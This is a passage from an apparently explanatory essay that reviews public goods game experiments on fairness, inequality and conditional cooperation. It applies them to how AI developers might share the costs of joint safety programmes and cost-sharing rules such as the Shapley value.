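They then simulated the game with players who formed expectations in this way but contributed exactly what they expected others to give. Contributions stayed close to 8. When the simulated players instead followed the tables the real students filled in, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment, so pessimism resulted from the decline rather than causing it.

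On average, the students' tables implied a contribution of about 0.96 units plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. If everyone in a group followed this rule, started at 8 units and expected each round to be like the last, they would each contribute 4.4 units in the next round, then 2.8 and then 2.1. The real decline was slower because players revised their expectations only gradually. In simulations where everyone followed the average rule, contributions fell at nearly the same rate as with the real mixture of types, except in the last few rounds, so a group can lose most of its contributions even if it has no free riders.

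Contributions to a joint safety programme could decline year after year because each member gave a little less than it expected from the others, even if none had a grievance. A grievance could still start or speed up the decline. Suppose one of four developers cuts its contribution by 10 units because its managers think its share is unfair. Each of the other three then sees the average contribution of its partners fall by 3.3 units. If they expect the cut to last and follow the students' average rule, each gives about 1.4 units less than it otherwise would have, which brings the total loss to a little over 14 units.

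Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested how far changes in contributions spread. Groups of 24 people played the game over the web, each with a limited set of neighbours, and in some sessions the experimenters planted artificial players who contributed either everything or nothing. People responded about as much to low contributions as to high ones, but the benefit of a generous planted player reached only its direct neighbours. This limit may do little to protect frontier developers from the effects of each other's low contributions, since they watch each other closely.

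### Are the players just confused?

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Stuart West and their co-workers doubt that these experiments measure fairness at all. They argue that many players contribute because they misunderstand how to make money in the game, then contribute less as they learn. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), people played with computers, whose welfare could not have concerned them, yet they still divided into the same types, including conditional cooperators. Those who misunderstood the game cooperated more. The usual control questions, which Fischbacher and colleagues also used, did not guarantee that players understood the game.

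Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tried to separate learning from disappointment with others. They had 616 participants play nine rounds of the same game in fixed groups. After each round, 53 groups saw only what their members had contributed, 40 saw only their own earnings, 40 saw both, and 21 saw neither. Players who understand the rules can work out their earnings from the contributions, so showing them their earnings should make no difference.

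Contributions fell faster in the groups that saw only their earnings than in those that saw only contributions. The difference was 1.7 percentage points per round (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 2.7), or about 14 percentage points by the ninth round. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that information about other people's contributions had little or no effect. The result is hard to explain if disappointed cooperators cause the whole decline. However, showing people their earnings every round may also turn their attention to money, so learning may not account for all of the faster decline.

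Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, using data on 237 published games. Contributions fell faster in games where players' own choices affected their earnings more, which makes it easier to learn that contributing loses money.

Other researchers tried to remove the confusion to see whether cooperation remained. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's income. This had no statistically significant effect on the contribution tables or on contributions and expectations in repeated play. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training. Participants then contributed more with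 human partners than with computers, and the mix of player types differed too.

The training may not have worked as well as Wang and colleagues believed. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of participants in the second of the two experiments still answered incorrectly when asked whether the most profitable contribution in a round depends on what others contribute, which it doesn't. In an earlier experiment with 2,042 people, about 40 percent misunderstood a question closer to the one Wang and colleagues preferred. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the study had no comparison group with less training, and that participants contributed substantial amounts even to computers. Wang and colleagues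 had suggested that social norms might explain those contributions. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, they maintain that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

The share of people who match others out of fairness is probably well below the 50 or 55 percent that the tables indicate, since some people fill in the same pattern when their partner is a computer. People contribute more when their partners are human, which suggests that some social motive remains. It could be a dislike of inequality, a wish to return kindness, or a habit of doing what others do.

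Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players are confused and wrongly think their contribution can influence what others give in the same round of an anonymous, one-round game. An AI developer that expects its rivals to respond to its contribution over several years may well be right. Learning from payoffs could easily happen in a company. If its finance department finds that joint testing costs more than it returns, the company may cut its contribution without anyone feeling resentful.

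### What carries over to a company

The parameters α and β describe a person's feelings, but a company's contribution results from decisions by directors, investors, managers and staff. These people may compare the company with different rivals or by different measures. Investors can compare profits across the industry, while an engineer on a joint testing team sees how many people the other companies have sent.

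Dislike of being ahead is probably the part of Fehr and Schmidt's model that applies least well to companies. At a marginal return of 0.8, a player contributes only if β, the strength of that dislike, is above 0.2. A director would struggle to persuade shareholders to give up money just because the company was doing better than its rivals. If β is zero, the model predicts no contributions at any return below 1, so there are none for unfairness to reduce. A company that does contribute must have some other reason, such as its reputation, the hope that rivals will reciprocate, or a marginal return above 1.

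Dislike of being behind could still matter to such a company. The developer with a return of 1.2 that contributes alone ends with 24 units, 4 behind each of the others. Its utility is 24 − 4α, compared with 20 if it contributes nothing. If its managers act on an α above 1, they will stop contributing, and their company will earn 4 units less. A board that looks only at the company's own earnings would overrule them, so the effect of resentment depends partly on who makes the final decision.

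Fairness may also matter more inside a shared programme than in the market. Fehr and Schmidt show that competition can make even very fair-minded players act selfishly, because no single player can prevent an unequal outcome. This changes if a player can force a more equal result by destroying some of the gains. A developer can't equalise an industry's profits by charging less for its product, but it may be able to stop a joint test by withholding computing power that the other members need.

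For a similar reason, Fehr and Schmidt expect fairness to matter more in labour markets than in most markets for goods, since workers who feel underpaid can put in less effort. They cite studies in which firms avoided cutting wages in a recession because they feared that workers would see the cuts as unfair and lose morale. Managers can therefore act on other people's sense of fairness without sharing it. If a company's engineers resent doing most of the work on a joint project, their managers may reduce the company's part so that the engineers don't leave. The engineers may also work less hard while the company's official contribution stays the same.

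Managers have a reason to call a burden unfair even when they don't believe it is, because complaining may win their company a smaller share. Their objection is more credible when the company loses something by acting on it, as responders in the ultimatum game lose money by rejecting an unfair offer. A developer that complains but keeps contributing may only be bargaining. Leaving a programme worth more to the developer than its share of the cost is stronger evidence that its managers think the burden is unfair, although they may be accepting a loss now in the hope of better terms later.

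## Experiments in groups whose members differ

Most experiments on conditional cooperation give every player the same resources and the same return, but frontier developers differ. One may have several times another's computing power, a more skilled safety team, or more to lose from an accident. Researchers have also run contribution games in which players differ in how much they have to give (their endowment), how much good each unit they give does (their productivity), or how much they get back from the public good. The players were again mostly students. The results show more clearly whether these differences lower contributions than why they might.

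### Unequal resources

In *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* (Hariskos, Neitzel and Sääksvuori, 2023), 192 people in Hamburg, mostly students, earned their endowments. In each group of four, the two who encoded the most words in ten minutes received more units per round than the other two. The group then played 15 rounds of the contribution game with a marginal return of 0.4. Two players gave first, and the other two gave after seeing what the first two had given. Every group had 80 units per round. In half the groups, the richer players had 25 units each and the poorer players had 15. In the other half, they had 30 and 10.

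| | Weakly unequal groups (25 and 15) | Strongly unequal groups (30 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Richer players' average | 10.2 (41% of endowment) | 6.3 (21%) |
| Poorer players' average | 7.8 (52%) | 4.0 (40%) |

The richer players in the strongly unequal groups had 5 units more than those in the weakly unequal groups but gave about 4 units less. Average contributions were already lower in the strongly unequal groups in the first round (8.2 units compared with 12.3), before anyone could resent what others had given. Hariskos and colleagues suggest that the richer players may have expected cooperation to be difficult. Low contributions then seem to have led to more low contributions. The difference between the two kinds of group shrank from 3.9 units to 1.1 when the analysis controlled for what the rest of a player's group had given in the previous round.

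Players also disagreed about how much each of them should give. Hariskos and colleagues asked 100 people who had not played what a fair contribution would be, and on average they suggested about half of each player's endowment. In the weakly unequal groups, poorer players who gave second tended to match the share that others had given, while richer players tended to match the number of units, so each side favoured the rule under which it gave less. For example, if two poorer players each give 6 of their 15 units, or 40 percent, a richer player gives 6 units to match the amount but 10 to match the share.

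In the strongly unequal groups, this contrast between richer and poorer players disappeared and contributions became more scattered. Disagreement about the right rule may have lowered contributions, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the change in endowments could have caused both the scatter and the low contributions. The experiment had no groups with equal endowments, so it only compares strongly unequal groups with less unequal ones.

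According to Hariskos and colleagues, Claudia Keser and co-workers also found significantly lower total contributions under strong inequality than under weak inequality. Several teams found that groups with unequal endowments contributed less than fully equal groups, but two studies by Kenneth Chan and co-workers found that they contributed more, and others found no difference.

Inequality can also change where contributions go. In *Inequality, role reversal and cooperation in multiple group membership settings*, players could give to a local public good or to a global one. Players with large endowments gave a smaller share of their endowment to each good than players with small endowments did. Players with small endowments gave the same total share as people in equal groups, but moved some of it to their local good. A small AI developer could similarly move engineers from an industry-wide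 project to one with a few close partners without changing its total contribution.

Richer players in these experiments often gave more than poorer ones but a smaller share of what they had. If AI developers split safety costs this way, both large and small ones could call the split unfair, the large because they paid more and the small because the large gave up a smaller share of their resources.

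### Unequal benefits

Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2013), in *Heterogeneous reactions to heterogeneity in returns from public goods*, gave each of 228 students in Konstanz 20 units to keep or contribute in a four-player game. In one version, every player received 0.4 units for each unit anyone contributed. In another, two players received 0.3 and two received 0.5, so each contributed unit was still worth 1.6 to the group. Every student made decisions for both versions and, in the second, for both the low and the high return.

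The students made an ordinary contribution in each case. They also filled in a table of conditional contributions, as in the earlier Zurich experiment.

| | Everyone at 0.4 | Own return 0.3 | Own return 0.5 | Average of 0.3 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contribution | 8.36 | 4.67 | 8.59 | 6.63 |
| Average entry in the table | 5.81 | 5.10 | 6.31 | 5.70 |

Unequal returns reduced ordinary contributions by about 20 percent, from 8.36 to 6.63. The average table entry barely changed, and the change was not statistically significant. Players' expectations of what others will give affect their ordinary contributions but not their table entries. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier conclude that unequal returns reduced contributions mainly by making players more pessimistic about what others would give. They inferred this from the difference between the two measures and didn't ask players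 what they expected.

Players had good reason to be unsure what the others would do. If all four give 10 units, the high-return players end with 30 and the low-return players with 22. If the high-return players give 14 and the low-return players give 6, everyone ends with 26. A player who believes in equal contributions would expect the first arrangement, and one who believes in equal payoffs would expect the second. When all returns are equal, both beliefs lead to the same contributions.

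The averages also hide large differences between students. Of the 144 conditional cooperators, about a third filled in their tables in almost the same way whether or not returns were equal. Another 17 percent gave more when their own return was high and less when it was low. A further 17 percent cut their entries by almost 5 units in both cases.

This last group is the most interesting for the question of unfairness because its members gave less when their own return rose from 0.4 to 0.5, even though contributing had become cheaper for them. Self-interest doesn't explain that, so they may have disliked the inequality itself. However, the group had only 24 people, and the researchers sorted people by how their entries had changed, so some may be in it because they answered carelessly. About 10 other students gave more in both cases.

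If developers resemble the average student, unequal benefits may reduce contributions mainly by lowering what developers expect each other to contribute. Managers willing to match their rivals' contributions might still give little because they assume that rivals who gain less will hold back. Evidence that those rivals are contributing could then raise contributions, even if the benefits remained unequal.

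### Unequal productivity

A member with low productivity is in much the same position as one with high costs. If one developer's engineers need two weeks for a test that another's can finish in one, the first developer has to spend twice as much engineering time to get the same result.

Dorner, Tucker and Hassan (2020), in *A veil of ignorance*, had 220 people at the University of Waikato in New Zealand play ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In the control groups, each unit contributed returned 0.6 to every member. In other groups, units from two members returned 0.9 to everyone and units from the other two returned 0.3, and a computer redrew these roles every round. In two further versions, players learned their productivity only after contributing. In one version they knew beforehand that high and low productivity were equally likely, and in the other they knew nothing about the odds.

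| Productivity | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10.4 |
| Unequal, known before contributing | 9.8 |
| Unequal, even odds | 8.9 |
| Unequal, unknown odds | 9.7 |

Contributions in the control groups fell from 12.2 in the first round to 7.3 in the last. In the other groups they started at about 10 and stayed fairly level. Dorner and colleagues compared whole groups and found no average that differed significantly from the control. With a less demanding test on individual decisions, they found lower contributions with even odds.

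The evidence that contributions held steady is also weaker than it appears. Dorner and colleagues base it on the declines in the three unequal versions not being statistically significant, but they didn't directly test whether those declines were slower than the one in the control groups. With known productivity, the estimated fall was about 0.24 units per round, compared with 0.51 in the control groups, and both estimates are imprecise.

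When players knew their productivity, those with high productivity gave about 7 units more than those with low productivity. They may have felt obliged to give more, but they also lost much less by giving. Each unit they gave returned 0.9 to every player, including the giver, so the giver lost 0.1, compared with 0.7 for a player with low productivity.

Fangfang Tan ran a similar game in 2008 and found that contributions were low and declined. Her players kept the same productivity throughout. Dorner and colleagues think this explains the different results, because their players never knew who would be productive in the next round. They compare this uncertainty to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. The explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison between two separate experiments.

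If it is right, developers may tolerate an unequal burden more easily when they expect the roles to change. The company with the strongest safety team this year might accept doing most of the testing if another company is likely to have the strongest team next year, but it has less reason to accept this if it expects to carry the burden permanently.

### When productive members also have more resources

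Developers tend to differ in several ways at once, and the combined effect of these differences can be quite unlike the effect of each one alone. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) tested several combinations of differences in 16 versions of the contribution game with almost 1,700 students at Beijing Normal University. Ten versions had two players and six had four. Players knew everyone's endowment and productivity but could not communicate.

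In half the versions the returns were linear, meaning that the reward grew in proportion to what the players gave. The experimenters multiplied each player's contribution by that player's productivity, added the results and split the total equally. In the two-player game,

payoff = own endowment − own contribution + ½ × (p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the two contributions and p₁ and p₂ are the productivities. The pair always had 48 units per round between them. The 550 participants in the two-player linear games played in fixed pairs for at least 20 rounds, then swapped roles and played again with someone new.

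The table gives the five versions. The payoffs follow from the formula, and the last column reports what players actually gave.

| Version | Endowments | Productivities | Each player's payoff if both give everything | Player 1's gain compared with nobody giving | Share of endowments given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 24 and 24 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 38.4 | 14.4 | about 70% |
| Unequal productivity | 24 and 24 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 38.4 | 14.4 | about 70% |
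| Aligned inequality | 36 and 12 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 42 | 6 | about 70% |
| Unequal endowments | 36 and 12 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 38.4 | 2.4 | between 55% and 70% |
| Misaligned inequality | 36 and 12 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 34.8 | −1.2 | about 55% |

Total payoff was highest when the more productive player also had the larger endowment (aligned inequality) and lowest when that player had the smaller one (misaligned inequality). Players under aligned inequality didn't give a noticeably larger share of their endowments than equal players did, but the same share produced a higher total payoff because most of the units came from the more productive player. If both players gave exactly 70 percent, an equal pair would end with about 68 units and an aligned pair with about 73.

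Player 1's gain from full cooperation helps to explain the contributions. Under misaligned inequality, player 1 starts with 36 units and ends with 34.8 if both players give everything, so player 1 does better by keeping all 36. The other player therefore cannot make full cooperation worthwhile for player 1 by threatening to stop contributing. Compared with no cooperation, player 1 gains 2.4 units from full cooperation when only the endowments are unequal, and 6 units under aligned inequality.

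The rate at which both players gave everything they had followed the same pattern, at 43.5 percent of rounds under aligned inequality, 26.1 percent with unequal endowments alone, and 18.3 percent under misaligned inequality. Players also tended to give more after their partner had given more. Such reciprocity can sustain cooperation between unequal players if each responds to the share the other gives.

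Hauser and co-workers reported in 2019 that aligned inequality raises total payoff in two-player games with linear returns. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang followed their procedure with a rather different pool of participants and confirmed the result. They also ran linear games with 312 people in groups of four, where each pair of roles appeared twice. Aligned inequality again gave the highest total payoff, but players this time contributed a similar share under equality, aligned inequality and misaligned inequality.

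The comparable case in AI would be a joint project whose benefits grow steadily with each contribution, such as a shared collection of incident reports. A large developer with a highly effective safety team could do most of the work and still gain. The arrangement would be less stable if the large developer had plenty of money and staff but little skill at safety work, while a small laboratory had the skill but little money or staff.

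### When contributions must reach a threshold

The effect of inequality reversed when Wang, Hilbe and Zhang changed how the public good paid out. In the threshold games, each player received 20 units if the pair's contributions, multiplied by their productivities, reached a set level, and nothing otherwise. Players would just reach that level if each gave half of their endowment. Total payoffs were lower in all three versions with unequal endowments, whether or not the richer player was also more productive.

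The version with endowments of 36 and 12 and equal productivity shows how this could happen. Players could reasonably think of two ways to reach the threshold of 24.

| Richer and poorer player give | Total given | Result | Richer player ends with | Poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 (equal amounts) | 24 | reached | 44 | 20 |
| 18 and 6 (equal shares) | 24 | reached | 38 | 26 |
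| 12 and 6 | 18 | missed | 24 | 6 |
| 18 and 12 | 30 | exceeded | 38 | 20 |

The richer player keeps more when both give equal amounts, while the poorer player keeps more when both give equal shares of their endowments. If each follows the rule under which they give less, they give 12 and 6, miss the threshold and lose what they gave. This leaves them 30 units in total, compared with 64 if they had agreed on either rule and 48 if neither had given anything. In the linear game with the same endowments, giving 12 and 6 would have left them with 58.8 units, more than if they had given nothing.

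Wang, Hilbe and Zhang give roughly this explanation for the reversal. In a linear game, players who disagree about the right split lose some of the possible gain, and reciprocity can bring them towards full contributions. In a threshold game, many splits would work, and the players have to choose the same one. Reciprocity is less useful there because when one player gives more, the other can give less. Players' contributions in the threshold games were only weakly related to what their partner had given in the previous round, or moved in the opposite direction.

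Unequal pairs did particularly badly in the first few rounds, when many gave too little or too much in total. They improved with experience, as one would expect if the main problem was working out what the other player intended. But groups of four with unequal endowments had low success rates throughout the 20 rounds, perhaps because a common rule is harder to find with more members.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang also built a computer model of how players learn, in which a player's utility is

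payoff − β × |c₁ − c₂| ÷ (larger endowment) − γ × |c₁ ÷ e₁ − c₂ ÷ e₂|.

Here e₁ and e₂ are the endowments, β measures dislike of unequal amounts, and γ measures dislike of unequal shares. In the linear games, the model matched total payoffs best with a β of zero and a γ of 14, so dislike of unequal shares was enough. In the threshold games, the best matches all had both β and γ above zero. This fits the idea that two standards of fairness were competing, but the researchers chose the values to match players' results, so the values aren't independent evidence of what players thought was fair.

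Fairness and efficiency can also conflict when a group must reach a threshold. When the player with 36 units is three times as productive as the player with 12, the threshold is 60, and the group uses the fewest units if the richer player gives 20 alone. That player then ends with 36, the same number as at the start, while the poorer player ends with 32. If both players give half of their own units instead, they end with 38 and 26, which is 4 units less in total. Giving half was the most common choice, although in a substantial proportion of groups only the richer player gave.

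The 2026 paper reuses data from three versions of the experiment in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023), so their threshold results overlap. The earlier paper, which had 558 participants, also tests a milder form of inequality and gives more detail about why pairs failed. About 90 percent of pairs reached the threshold when players were equal or differed only in productivity. Pairs with unequal endowments succeeded less often, even when one player had only twice as much as the other.

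When these pairs failed, it was usually because the richer player gave less than half of their endowment or because both players did. Only a small minority failed because the poorer player alone gave too little. This counts against the idea that poorer members are mainly responsible when unequal groups fail.

A shared test facility with a fixed cost could go unfunded for a similar reason. A large developer might offer the same fee as everyone else while a small one offers the same percentage of revenue, leaving the total too low even though either formula would have covered the cost if everyone had used it. Developers have an advantage over the students because they can negotiate before committing any money. But the students knew exactly how much they needed to raise and what success was worth, and developers often won't.

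### Contributing to avoid a loss

Some shared safety work is meant to prevent a disaster rather than to produce a benefit. Milinski and co-workers built a game with this kind of goal in 2008 to simulate dangerous climate change, and many researchers have since used versions of it. Players contribute over several rounds, and the group must reach a target by the end to avoid the risk of a loss. Tavoni and co-workers used such a game in 2011 to study inequality and communication.

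Wang, Couto and colleagues reviewed experiments with this and other threshold games and reported that unequal endowments generally made groups less successful. Richer players often gave more than they would have in an equal group, but poorer players often reduced their contributions by more than this increase. These results contradict some theoretical models, which suggested that differences in wealth could help groups reach the target.

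Communication between players reduced the harm, and so did an intermediate target. Both let players learn what others intend while they can still respond. A staged programme could do the same for developers, for example by requiring each to show that it had completed one part of its safety work before any of them started the next.

In a threshold game with several rounds, unlike one with a single round, players may also wait to see what others do. If they wait too long, the group can no longer reach its target even if everyone then gives as much as possible. An agreed delay in releasing AI models could fail in this way if each developer waited for a rival to stop first.

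### The gap between inequality and perceived unfairness

Most of these experiments vary players' circumstances but don't measure whether players thought their burdens were unfair. A richer player may give a small share because they object to giving more than others, expect others to contribute little, or have little to gain from cooperation. Each explanation fits some of the results, and given the payoffs in the linear games, self-interest alone can explain much of the behavior.

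The available fairness ratings show that people's views and actions can differ. After playing the threshold games, participants told Wang, Couto and colleagues which contributions they considered fairest, and equal shares were clearly the most common answer. But when endowments were unequal, only about a quarter of pairs kept to equal shares during play. Many of the participants who contributed less than an equal share may therefore have known that others would think their contribution too small.

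Players answered after the game, so their experience of it may also have shaped their views. The outside observers in the Hamburg experiment didn't have this problem, but because they didn't contribute, their answers can't show whether a player who felt unfairly treated went on to give less. Ratings that players gave before contributing would be more useful.

The source of an inequality could matter too. Hariskos and colleagues made players earn their endowments partly because they expected this to strengthen the case for equal shares over equal amounts. But they had no groups with random endowments, so they couldn't measure the effect of earning them. Similarly, an AI company may accept a larger bill more readily if the company owes its size to luck than if its managers believe they earned it.

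What members know about each other can by itself change what they think is fair. Hariskos and colleagues describe work by van Dijk and Grodzka in which people who knew that endowments were unequal were more likely to prefer contributions in proportion to them, while people who didn't know were more likely to prefer equal contributions. A developer might therefore be content with a flat fee until it learned how much larger its rivals' budgets were.

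Tsvetkova, Vuculescu and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and fairness with heterogeneous endowments*, varied what players could see about each other in an online game with 777 participants. Players in groups of 16 to 20 received an endowment of 2, 4 or 6 resources per round, which they could keep or give to people of their choice. Each resource was worth 10 points if kept and 15 points to the recipient if given away. Some groups could see everyone's endowment, some everyone's score, some both, and some neither.

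Final scores were more equal in groups that could see them. When endowments were visible, the players who started with the least finished closer to those with average endowments. With no information, people relied more on returning gifts, and final scores followed endowments most closely. However, Tsvetkova and colleagues use "fairness" to describe how final scores are distributed, and did not measure whether players felt fairly treated. The players also chose their partners, so someone who disliked an exchange could give to another person without leaving a common project.

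The ultimatum game and the voting experiment come closer to isolating perceived unfairness, but they involved two-player games and didn't have unequal members share the cost of a public good. An experiment could isolate the effect of perceived unfairness in groups with unequal members by varying only how the members' burdens were set.

Inequality may also continue to affect a group after it ends. Hariskos and colleagues cite a public goods experiment by Ramalingam and Stoddard in which groups that had experienced inequality did not cooperate more once it was removed. Lasting resentment could explain that result, but so could a habit of giving little or an expectation that others would give little. Whatever the reason, developers that correct an uneven split after a dispute might not restore contributions to their earlier level.

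## Rules for a fair share, and disagreement over them

In the threshold games, either of two sharing rules would have met the target, but pairs of students often missed it, apparently because each player followed a different rule. AI developers would have more rules to disagree about. The main ones are equal amounts, an equal percentage of revenue, and shares that depend on what each developer gains, how much risk it creates or how much it can afford.

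### Five ways to divide a bill

A rule that everyone contributes the same amount is the easiest to check, because nobody has to disclose their finances. A defender of this rule can argue that members who happen to be rich, or to gain a lot, owe nothing extra for their luck. *The Role of Fairness Ideals in Coordination Failure and Success* (Baranski, Reuben and Riedl, 2025) describes this view as libertarian.

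If every developer gives the same percentage of its revenue, larger companies pay more. The group then has to decide which revenue counts. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so its share would depend heavily on whether the formula covered the whole company or only its AI products.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability to pay, since a developer can have large revenues and still lose money. A rule based on ability to pay might use profits or cash reserves instead, or exempt companies below a certain size.

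Under a benefit rule, a developer that stood to gain twice as much from the shared work would pay twice as much. But the developer knows best what it expects to gain, and it has a reason to understate it.

Charging members for the risk they create resembles making polluters pay. In the climate version, which Lange, Löschel and colleagues describe in *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, a country that produces 10 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions bears 10 percent of the cost of reducing them. Scientists can measure emissions in tonnes, but developers would have to agree on a stand-in for risk, such as the computing power used in training or the number of users. They would also have to agree on what period to cover. Counting every model a company had ever released would raise an established developer's share, while counting only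 current models would raise the share of a newcomer with a single powerful system.

Developers may also need to share a restriction rather than a bill. Under what Lange and colleagues call the sovereignty rule, every country cuts its current emissions by the same percentage. If developers each cut the computing power they used for new models by 10 percent, the largest would stay the largest. Smaller rivals might think that unfair, while the largest might object to any other rule.

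### What counts as an equal contribution

A group that agrees on equal contributions may still have much left to settle. In the four-developer contribution game, each developer has 20 units to spend, and every unit of safety work returns 0.4 units to each of the four. Suppose three of them can deliver a unit of work using 1 unit of their own resources, but the fourth needs 2 because its safety team is less experienced.

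| Arrangement | Work delivered | Each low-cost developer ends with | High-cost developer ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Each delivers 10 units of work | 40 | 26 | 16 | 94 |
| Each spends 20 units | 70 | 28 | 28 | 112 |
| Only the low-cost developers contribute, spending 20 each | 60 | 24 | 44 | 116 |

If each developer delivers 10 units of work, everyone gets 16 units back. The low-cost developers still have 10 of their own units and end with 26, while the high-cost developer has spent everything and ends with 16. If each developer spends 20 units instead, they all end with 28. Both arrangements are equal, but equal delivery leaves the high-cost developer with less than the 20 units it would have had if nobody had contributed. It also limits the other three developers to half of what they could deliver, because the high-cost developer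 can't deliver more than 10.

Equal spending isn't the most efficient arrangement either, because a unit of work from the high-cost developer costs 2 and is worth only 1.6 to the group. The group's total is highest when that developer does no work. But the companies doing the work would then have an obvious complaint, since they would end with 24 units each and the exempt developer with 44. If the exempt developer paid 5 units to each of the others, all four would end with 29, though that requires competitors to pay one another.

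Whichever rule the developers agree on, each of them can still gain by free riding.

### Dividing the cost of a shared facility

Judging whether a member's share is too high is easier when the member could do the work by itself. Suppose three developers need test facilities that would cost them 2, 5 and 12 units if each built its own (their stand-alone costs). The largest facility can serve all three, so by sharing it they spend 12 units in total instead of 19.

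| Rule | Smallest developer | Middle developer | Largest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each builds its own | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Equal amounts | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| In proportion to stand-alone cost | 1.26 | 3.16 | 7.58 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 2.17 | 9.17 |
| In proportion to revenue, at a ratio of 1:4:15 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 9.00 |

An equal split fails the stand-alone test, which requires that no member or group of members pay more than it would cost them to do the work without the rest. The smallest developer pays 4 for something it could build for 2. The middle developer pays 1 unit less than it would alone, but it and the smallest developer together pay 8, and they could build a facility that served them both for 5. The largest developer pays only 4, although its needs add 7 to the cost.

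Under the Shapley value, each member pays the average cost it adds across all the orders in which the members could join. If the developers join from smallest to largest, the first adds 2 to the cost, the second adds 3 and the third adds 7. If the largest joins first, it adds all 12 and the others add nothing. Across the six possible orders, the smallest developer adds 2 twice and nothing four times, an average of 0.67. The middle developer adds 5 twice, 3 once and nothing three times, an average of 2.17. The same shares result if all three developers split the first 2 units of cost equally, the two larger ones split the next 3 equally, and the largest pays the last 7.

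Splitting the cost by revenue gives almost the same shares here, but only because the developers that need more also earn more. If revenues were in the ratio 15:4:1, the company with the smallest needs would pay 9 units for a facility it could build alone for 2.

The stand-alone test rules out some splits but leaves more than one possible. The largest developer could pay anything from 7 to 12 units and still pass the test, so the three developers could still argue over 5 units, or more than 40 percent of the bill. The test also does not account for how much risk each developer creates or how much it can afford.

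Developers may also misreport their needs. If the middle developer claimed to need only a facility costing 2, its Shapley share would fall from 2.17 to 0.67, and the group would still build the large facility because the largest member needs it. The middle developer would gain from the lie unless the others could restrict it to the tests it had paid for.

The test is most useful for facilities that can turn non-payers away. A developer can use published research for free, so it may not agree to pay even a share far below its stand-alone cost.

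### What people with no stake consider fair

Outsiders disagree about fair shares too, even though they have nothing to gain from any particular rule. In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl asked 225 students in Amsterdam to act as neutral arbitrators and judge how much the members of a three-player contribution game should give. In the basic version, each player had 20 points, and every point contributed returned 0.5 points to each player. In three other versions, one player had an advantage.

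Reuben and Riedl first asked the students how much each player should give. The most common answer in every version was that everyone should give as much as possible, but 59 percent of students said this when the players were identical and only 31 percent when one player benefited more than the others. Reuben and Riedl then described a player who gave less than the maximum and asked what the other two should give.

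| Group | Equal amounts | In proportion to endowment or benefit | Whatever equalises earnings | The maximum | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical players | 74% | – | – | 13% | 13% |
| One has 40 points but can give only 20 | 32% | 24% | 14% | 3% | 27% |
| One has 40 points and can give all 40 | 12% | 36% | 26% | 2% | 24% |
| One gets back 0.75 per point instead of 0.5 | 16% | 24% | 29% | 0% | 31% |

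When the players are identical, equal contributions are also proportional and lead to equal earnings, so the table treats the three rules as one. In the other versions, the rules call for different contributions, and no more than 36 percent of the students favored any one rule. Opinions varied most when players benefited differently.

The cap on contributions had a surprisingly large effect. The richer player has 40 points in both of the middle rows, but support for equal amounts was 32 percent when that player could give only 20 and 12 percent when the player could give all 40. People apparently judge a contribution partly by what the member could have given. A large developer that sent ten engineers to a joint testing team might look fair if the team had room for only ten from each company, but stingy if it could have sent forty.

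### Agreement without enforcement

Reuben and Riedl also had 210 people play these games for money, in fixed groups of three for ten rounds. In some groups, players could punish one another after seeing what everyone had given. For each punishment point, the punisher lost 1 point and the target lost 3.

| Group | Ordinary players, no punishment | Advantaged player, no punishment | Ordinary players, with punishment | Advantaged player, with punishment |
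|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical players | 4.2 | – | 16.2 | – |
| One has 40 points but can give only 20 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| One has 40 points and can give all 40 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 28.3 |
| One gets back 0.75 per point | 8.6 | 9.9 | 12.2 | 14.6 |

Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero in every kind of group. Groups of identical players had the least to disagree about but gave the least. These differences may be chance, since there were only six or seven groups of each kind. Still, the results show no sign that disagreement about fairness made free riding worse, and they suggest that agreeing on a fair rule does little for contributions if members can't enforce it.

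When players could punish, contributions stayed level, and the advantaged player's share depended on the type of advantage. Players with 40 points gave about the same amount as the others when they could give only 20, and almost twice as much when they could give everything. The survey also found these rules the most popular for those two cases. About 40 percent of all groups reached full contributions in at least five rounds. However, punishment is expensive. Average earnings with punishment rose over the ten rounds but were not significantly higher than without it.

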